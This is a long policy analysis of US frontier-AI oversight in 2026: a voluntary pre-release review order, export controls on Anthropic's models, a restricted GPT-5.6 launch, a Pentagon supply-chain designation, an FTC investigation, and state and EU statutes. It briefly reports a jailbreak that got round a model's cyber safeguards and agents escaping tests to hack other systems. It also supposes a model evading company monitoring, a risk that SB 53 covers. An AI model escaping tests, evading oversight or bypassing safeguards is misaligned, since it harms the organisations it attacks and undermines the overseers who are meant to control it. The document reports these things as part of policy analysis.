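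The text allows the government to have access to a model more than 30 days before its public release. If a developer plans to give a model to hospitals and power companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, the government could have access from 30 January, about two months before the public. News reports have often described the period as 30 days before public release, as Agence France-Presse did in The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*.

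The second step may be the hardest. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, explains that a model that seems unremarkable in an isolated test can become a powerful hacking tool when connected to other software and given access to real systems. The NSA could therefore clear a model in June and find it dangerous in August, even though its weights had not changed.

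Developers have little protection if they disagree with the result. The order sets no deadline for the government's answer and no appeal procedure. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that a company will struggle to challenge a designation when the evidence is classified and the standard is undefined.

The licensing clause limits only what officials can do under section 3. Section 5 leaves their powers under other laws intact. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

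Congress provided no new money for the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked for funds in 2027 for one of its new tasks, a clearinghouse where companies and agencies share information about software flaws and coordinate repairs. The order also left unclear who would do the technical work of building the classified test, and with what resources.

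### The unpublished framework

The government had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework for steps three to five, and it apparently finished on time. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen details of the framework before officials briefed companies the next day. Nvidia and Microsoft also reportedly attended the briefing. It came surprisingly late, given that the order called for officials to design the framework "with AI developers". Semafor's sources expected the framework to resemble the government's existing reviews.

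The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that remained unclear, including which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Outsiders were also unsure whether participating developers could still share their models with foreign governments.

Reporters have learned some of the contents from people who know the plans. Most importantly, the review applies only to closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that models people can download would be exempt, although the order itself does not distinguish between the two kinds.

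The exemption may help American companies compete with Chinese developers, whose models are often free to download, but it is hard to defend on security grounds. A check before release is more valuable for downloadable models, because nobody can recall them once thousands of people have copies, whereas OpenAI can withdraw a closed model if someone finds a dangerous use for it.

The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) adds, citing Axios, that the models stay in secure environments during the review and that company employees have only limited use of them for 30 days. The administration has not confirmed this. If it is true, the framework also restricts internal use, which section 3 of the order does not mention.

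OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its new model, Astra, for review and called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the companies nor the government must publish the results or even confirm that a review took place. There is no public list of participants, and the government has published no findings. "Productive" could therefore mean that officials found serious flaws and OpenAI fixed them, or only that the meetings went well.

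The secrecy drew objections from several sides. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. A coalition from the left and the right made the same demand, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Federal agencies also faced a lawsuit by early September, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

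Executive Order 14434, signed on 29 September, switched official usage to the term "super intelligence" in correspondence and other "non-statutory documents". It gives officials 60 days to propose a federal definition. The order does not change any statute, the review under Executive Order 14409 or the duties of developers.

### One model under two orders

Suppose a company trains a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the finished model is very good at breaking into computer systems. The company trains it on a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second and connections fast enough for the cluster to count under Biden's order. At 40% of that speed, training takes about 39 days.

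The table assumes that Commerce has demanded reports from the company under Biden's order, and that the NSA would find the model above its classified threshold under Trump's order.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Why the order applies | The training run is twice the size of the threshold | The model's cyber skills are above the threshold |
| What the company must do | Report its training plans, its security measures, who holds the weights, the results of its safety tests, and the location and power of its cluster | Nothing |
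| What the company may do | Train, use and release the model without approval | Ask whether the model is covered, offer access for up to 30 days and help to choose trusted partners, or release the model without doing any of this |
| What follows a refusal | For wilful refusal, a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison under the Defense Production Act | No penalty in the order |
| What officials learn | What the company reports, starting before training | What they find by testing the model themselves, if the company agrees |

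Biden's order has more power to compel companies, but a cooperative company may give the government more under Trump's. Officials who can test a model directly don't have to rely on the company's account of what it can do.

If a second company reached the same hacking skill with only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, Biden's order would not have required it to report the model, because the training run was half the size of the reporting threshold. The NSA could still designate the model under Trump's order. If a third company used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model that was weak at hacking but had dangerous knowledge of biological viruses, Biden's order would have required a report, but Trump's would not cover the model.

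A company can tell before training whether a model will exceed a computing threshold. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models over time. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they can only be run once a model exists. A government could use computing power to decide which companies must report and tests to decide which models need more attention.

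### Arguments over the voluntary review

Sacks, who had opposed the draft, called the shorter access period "a game changer" because labs could comply without delaying their releases. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* also quotes his view that the order should apply only to models with a real jump in cyber skill, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and not to every new version. The order does not contain that limit, but officials could achieve the same effect by setting a high threshold. The review would then place little burden on most developers, and the NSA could concentrate on a few models.

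Some supporters also defend at least part of the secrecy. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that nobody yet has a reliable way to certify a model as safe, so the government has little to hide. On this view, the review is valuable mainly because it gives officials early knowledge of what new models can do, which could help with both cyber attack and defence. This is a good reason to keep the findings secret, but it does not explain why the public can't know which companies take part or how long a review may last.

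De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, and proposes a compromise on secrecy. Officials have long published the technical limits that bring a product under export controls, such as encryption key length, while keeping their assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests that the government could do the same with AI by publishing a rough measure of computing power or capability. Developers would then know whether to expect a review without hackers learning much.

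Others think a voluntary review is too weak, however open it is. The Congressional Research Service says it could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, wrote on LinkedIn that the country still had no "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating the security of frontier models.

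Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants Congress to require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and submit to outside audits. Under her plan, the government would accredit private organisations to work inside the labs instead of checking every model itself. These organisations would call in federal or state enforcers if a company fell short. Accreditation would also address Desai's complaint about the Accord, that nobody has defined who is qualified to audit a developer.

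Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in Trump's White House, agreed with Trahan that Congress should act, though he wants a federal law to override state laws on frontier development. According to thezvi, Ball and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had both thought the arrangement in the cancelled draft was probably worse than no order. So some of the order's critics object to its form of oversight and would welcome a better one.

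A third group fears that the review is already compulsory in practice. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) made this argument in late June, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval two weeks after Anthropic had to withdraw its models. De Mooy thinks the labs probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. A legal commentary on Mondaq likewise predicts that a developer that does not participate will risk its reputation and attract national security scrutiny.

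If these critics are right, a secret, informal licence could be worse for developers than a public one. A company that fails a published test knows what to fix and can challenge a mistake. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that under a secret process, the public may suspect favouritism whether the government approves a model or objects to it. Smaller companies that officials did not brief also have to decide, without knowing the terms, whether to join.

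American developers could also lose foreign customers because of the uncertainty. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* predicts that few foreign businesses will want to depend on models that Washington can switch off overnight, and that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify them. Biden's order was compulsory, but its thresholds were public. By late June some people in the industry wanted a return to his style of regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

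Calling Executive Order 14409 "licensing" overstates its legal effect, because a developer can decline a review and still release its model lawfully. The critics' case depends on how the government might use its other powers after a refusal. Their case would be much weaker if a leading developer had openly refused a review and released a highly capable model without trouble. But because the reviews are confidential, outsiders might never hear of a refusal.

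The White House could remove much of the uncertainty without Congress by publishing a rough threshold, promising an answer within a fixed number of days and stating that it will not punish a company for declining. Developers would still have to trust the last promise, because a president could change his mind and use export controls against a lab that declined.

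## When the executive compels a company without a new law

Executive Order 14409 created no licence, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence for two of its models. During the year the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, barred Anthropic's products from defence work and demanded internal documents from both companies, all without a new law.

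### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The hacking capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had worried officials and Wall Street. Anthropic released a version called Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against cybersecurity tasks. On 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The restriction applied even to foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

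Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that night, including American customers. It had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing a few weeks earlier, which gave it a strong reason to settle the matter quickly.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic described these partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

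According to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", and Anthropic thanked those who had helped restore the models. In their statements, neither mentioned any commitment the company had made in return. Customers could not tell from the statements whether Anthropic had changed the model or officials had reconsidered.

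Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, a law firm's analysis, identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

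The government has a reasonable case on both grounds. A model that can find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them would plainly help a foreign intelligence service. The 2018 Act also expressly mentions informing a person that they need a licence as a way of imposing interim controls. But the law firm found three steps in the letter that Commerce had never taken before:

- **Controlling the model itself.** A rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only model weights.
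- **Treating online use as an export.** In 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code.
- **Covering the whole world.** Commerce applied a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to every foreign national, whatever their country or purpose.

The government's legal case is weakest on online use. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. This suggests that Commerce does not have that power yet, although lawmakers sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority under the statute.

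### Two explanations for the controls

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. The law firm's analysis, citing public reports, similarly describes a US company warning senior officials that researchers had found a way to access the model's unrestricted hacking skills.

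In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed how serious this was. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. It added that testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a way to defeat them broadly.

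Anthropic added that probably no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that applying this standard to everyone would therefore stop nearly all new releases. The company was defending its own product, and officials may have known more than they told it. Outsiders can't judge, because the government did not publish its evidence.

The other explanation is that the controls resulted from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its Claude models. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, notes that the restrictions came after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and that Anthropic still did not know the reason for them. The sequence is weak evidence of a connection, because the two actions were three months apart and came from different departments, and Commerce lifted its controls while the Pentagon kept its label. But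 this explanation would have been much easier to test if Commerce had published its reason.

### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

In late June, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (Raj, 2026) calls this the government's first attempt to restrict a frontier model before its public release. According to a source in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026), both OpenAI and the administration thought the model was "on par" with Mythos.

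OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month. The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer and allow only about 20 partners at launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

In public, OpenAI said that it had told the government about the partners' participation, which could have been just a courtesy. Altman told staff more bluntly in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI also openly objected to the arrangement, saying that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

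OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request, since no order or statute required it to comply. It agreed because it saw a limited launch as a path to a public one. It also had Anthropic's experience to consider. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman discussed GPT-5.6 on 24 June with Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic 12 days earlier. OpenAI would have seen the risk of refusing even if Lutnick made no threat.

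The companies were also unsure who was in charge, because OpenAI's request came from the White House and Anthropic's order came from the Commerce Department. Brad Carson, who heads a political fundraising group that supports AI safety, told Gold that the government was right to recall dangerous models but that its approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

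The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for the government. Six months later it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* takes this account from the company's court papers.

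Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer with models on classified networks. The department could have let the contract lapse and bought from another company, but on 27 February 2026 Trump and the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, and his department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that contractors could no longer use those products in defence work. The government had never before designated an American company a supply-chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

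Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a separate court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation made under a defence procurement law, which defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She held that a company openly enforcing the terms of its contract did not fit that definition. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that she also found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

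The victory changed little for defence contractors, because the designation under the second statute remained. That statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) rests mainly on the way Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Those restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once. The company and the department had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas, and the department was unsure whether the model would work when needed. In the majority's view, a supplier that trains such limits into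 a product "manipulates" it, even if its motives are good.

A military has good reason to avoid software that might refuse an instruction during an operation, but the evidence of that danger was fairly weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter the government version of Claude after delivery.

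Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had been worried about threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Her objection matters beyond this contract because the government can use a broad power over AI developers to make models less restricted as well as safer, and here it was acting against a company for keeping a safeguard.

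Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are too few to support a confident forecast. The designation stays in force in the meantime.

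### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC's investigation became public on 30 September, a day after the companies signed the Accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for evidence. The demands, each more than 50 pages long, covered documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify, a source told Curi (2026, *Scoop*).

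The marketing materials could help the FTC prove deception, since it can compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. The agency can also act against unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. The FTC has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect customers' data. It could argue that a developer whose agents escape from a test and hack other computers was similarly careless.

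FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when their instructions to agents in security tests lead to hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. But the known victims of the hacks were organisations whose systems the agents entered, not people who had bought access to the models, so the FTC would need to connect those incidents with an injury to consumers or a misleading claim.

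The FTC can't approve a model before release, but a successful case could bind a company for years. The order Facebook accepted in 2012 required outside audits of its privacy practices every two years for 20 years. A similar order against an AI developer would make something like the Accord's promise of an external auditor legally binding, but only for that developer.

Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the group of federal officials that Trump announced in October. Curi reports that the Force declared that all companies in the industry must report incidents immediately and fix the causes, after what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. Congress did not create the Force, so a company that ignored this mandate would break the law only if a statute or contract already required it to report.

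### The five questions

| | Export controls on Anthropic | Request to OpenAI | Pentagon designation | FTC investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Anthropic | Nobody, legally | The department's offices and its contractors | The companies that receive demands |
| What must they do? | Obtain a licence before giving foreign nationals access | Limit the launch to about 20 approved partners, if OpenAI agrees | Stop using Anthropic's products in defence work | Hand over documents and, if the FTC requires it, testify |
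| Who checks? | The Commerce Department | White House officials | Contracting and security officers | FTC staff |
| What follows a breach? | Civil penalties or prosecution | No legal penalty, but officials might use another power | Loss of a contract, or a claim for breaching it | A court order to comply |
| Who can undo it? | Commerce, the president or Congress; a court on limited grounds | The White House, or OpenAI by refusing | The Defense Secretary, the president, a court or Congress | The FTC; a court can refuse to enforce a demand |

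The designation puts pressure on Anthropic by cutting off customers, but it does not order the company to do anything. Anthropic could probably end the dispute by accepting the Pentagon's terms. The request to OpenAI had the least legal force, but it still delayed a public launch.

### Whether existing powers make a statute unnecessary

Opponents of a frontier AI statute can argue from these cases that Congress might do better to leave officials with their existing flexible powers than to write rules that new models would soon make obsolete. Commerce took two models off the market in an evening, the White House restricted a third just by asking, and the FTC can question executives under oath.

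For that to be true, the powers would have to reach the dangerous models in time, and officials would need sound technical evidence. They would also have to treat similar companies alike, explain their decisions and give companies a fair chance to challenge them.

Existing powers cover more than their titles suggest. Export controls apply only where there is a foreign element, but frontier developers have customers abroad and employ foreign researchers. Lutnick's letter restricted use inside Anthropic because it covered the company's foreign employees. It could not have stopped American staff from training a dangerous model or running it internally. Export rules generally exempt software and technology that are already public, so they offer little protection once a developer has published a model's weights. Procurement powers depend on government business, and the FTC can act only on consumer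 injury or deception. None of the powers used in these cases requires every frontier developer to test its models before release.

The argument is strongest on speed, because no legislature could have responded to a reported jailbreak by the same evening. But older powers are not always fast. The FTC sent its demands about three months after the intrusion at Hugging Face. A statute can also provide for emergencies. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration used powers granted by Congress to ground the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order. Congress could let an AI regulator suspend a model at once and hear the developer's objections within days.

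The technical basis for the June controls is hard to defend from what is publicly known. The government helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, then restricted the model after a report from an outside company. It may have been right, since a new jailbreak can defeat safeguards that passed earlier tests. But Commerce named no capability that triggered the controls and no result that justified lifting them. Other developers therefore could not learn from the case how strong their own safeguards had to be.

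OpenAI and Anthropic also received different treatment for models that officials considered comparable. Anthropic got an order backed by criminal penalties, while OpenAI got a request. The difference may have been justified because Fable was already in public use and GPT-5.6 was not, and a reported jailbreak of a released model may call for a quicker response. OpenAI had also consulted officials about its launch for weeks, although Anthropic had worked with them on testing too. A published standard would let a company show whether such differences justified the unequal treatment.

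How fully the executive explains its reasons varies with the statute it uses. The 2018 supply-chain law required Hegseth to determine in writing that the designation was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The FTC must state in its demands what conduct it is investigating. Anthropic could dispute Hegseth's reasons in court because it knew what they were. Commerce gave the company no comparable explanation, and its staff had to work out from a report and some conversations what the problem might be.

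Appeals are weaker still. The export-control statute exempts most Commerce decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but usually not that they weighed the technical evidence badly. OpenAI had no formal decision to challenge, while Anthropic could challenge Hegseth's designation in the appeals court but waited more than six months for a ruling. In April the judges had refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending, even though they thought the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

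The executive can use existing powers to restrict a closed model with foreign users in an emergency, but these powers are poorly suited to routine supervision of developers. Commerce could fix some of the faults itself. Mondaq's analysis suggests that the department could publish a control with technical limits, much as De Mooy proposed for the voluntary review. But Commerce can't give itself authority over purely domestic training.

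In its 12 June statement, Anthropic said any power to block releases should be part of a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Congress would have to draft such a law carefully. Although the supply-chain statute already provides for notice, written findings and court review, three judges disagreed about whether the word "manipulate" covers an American company that openly builds limits into its own product.

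## Statutes that bind frontier developers

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026.

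The state laws mainly require companies to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. The EU law also requires companies to reduce the risks their models pose, and it lets the Commission order a model off the European market. None of the four laws requires a developer to get approval before training or releasing a model.

### What a statute adds

A statute applies even to companies that would never have signed a pledge. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. The legislature acted because not all developers were giving the public consistent and sufficient information. xAI did not join the White House commitments of 2023, but SB 53 applies to it if it trains a large enough model.

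A statute can also protect employees who report their employer. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish its safety staff for telling the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. An employee who sues only has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, to a much higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

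This protection covers only the small group of employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team might notice that a model keeps getting round the company's monitoring. California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports a breach of the Act, but the new section would not protect her for reporting a danger that involves no breach of the law. The section also does not protect anyone who goes to a journalist.

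Legislatures can also fund oversight. New York will charge large developers proportionate shares of the cost of running its new AI office. The state budget provides $10.4 million to implement the law, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If ten developers split that sum equally, each would pay just over $1 million, or about 0.2% of the revenue of a company that barely qualifies as large.

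A new governor of California can't cancel SB 53 by signing an order, as Trump did with Biden's reporting requirement, but Congress could override it with a federal law.

### What it costs

Lawmaking is slow. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The Act will take effect about a year and a half after the first vote. The EU took longer. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators had to add the rules for general-purpose models later.

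Thresholds also go out of date as training becomes more efficient. All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure in Biden's order. The total includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer can't avoid the law by splitting the work into stages.

California's lawmakers expected the threshold to become outdated, so they required the Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department can only recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature passes them. The EU gave its executive more power. The Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, and it can designate individual models that fall below the threshold.

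Trade groups often complain about having to follow different rules in different states. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of SB 53, and Anthropic as a supporter. New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, which reduces the burden of complying with all three laws. A developer can write one framework for all three states, but it must register in two of them and meet the shortest deadline.

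### California's SB 53

SB 53 defines two classes of company. A *frontier developer* has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it deploys a new frontier model, with details such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

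A large developer must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches one, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. The company must publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

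The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human supervision;
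- by evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 also covers some internal use. The Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company does not trigger a public report. But the framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Every three months, the company must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose a different reasonable schedule by telling the state in writing.

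The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has almost no revenue must still report critical incidents, yet the Act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final version has no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and adopted California's revenue threshold.

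The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from SB 53 in several ways. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The 72 hours begin when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has happened, so it can't gain time by delaying its investigation. It also needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

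The Act also lets the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's financial regulator, make rules and consider further reporting requirements without a new vote in the legislature. DIGIT can't lower the 10²⁶ threshold, though, because the statute sets it.

Large developers must file a statement of their owners, offices and contacts, and may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without one. Nothing in the statute lets DIGIT reject a filing because the model is dangerous, although the requirement resembles a licence. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. Over a full year that is $365,000, or less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

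New York's Act lacks SB 53's special protection for whistleblowers, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law. However, it has more staff to support it than SB 53 does. The Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* says that a new centre at Binghamton University will test advanced systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Hochul is also considering a requirement for an emergency mechanism to shut down an out-of-control model, as Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported in September.

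### Illinois's audits

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law takes its definitions almost word for word from California's, and its fines and 72-hour deadline match New York's. It also requires an annual audit by an independent third party. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), no other American law requires this of AI developers.

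The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as SB 315 is formally known, sets out how the audit works:

1. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first counts as large if that is later, a developer hires an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including text that the developer blacked out in its public documents. The developer may insist that auditors read the material on its premises and take no notes.
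3. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The report must also disclose conflicts of interest and what information the auditor reviewed.
4. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

These rules address several of Avani Desai's complaints about the Accord, but developers still choose their own auditors. The Act requires "demonstrated competence" but creates no body to accredit auditors. Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, are attempts to fill that gap.

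The audit tests whether the company has followed the Act and its own framework, but not whether the framework is any good. An auditor could therefore honestly give a clean report to a company that promised very little and kept its promises.

Illinois also requires whistleblower protections similar to California's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that developers must register and report incidents from 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start only in 2028.

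### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts general-purpose models by risk. Providers of all these models must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a *systemic risk*, a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

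The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The threshold in the three American state laws is ten times higher, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's stricter rules but outside all three state laws. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

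Providers of models with systemic risk must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require the provider to reduce a risk. As a last resort it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. None of the three state laws gives a regulator that power. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

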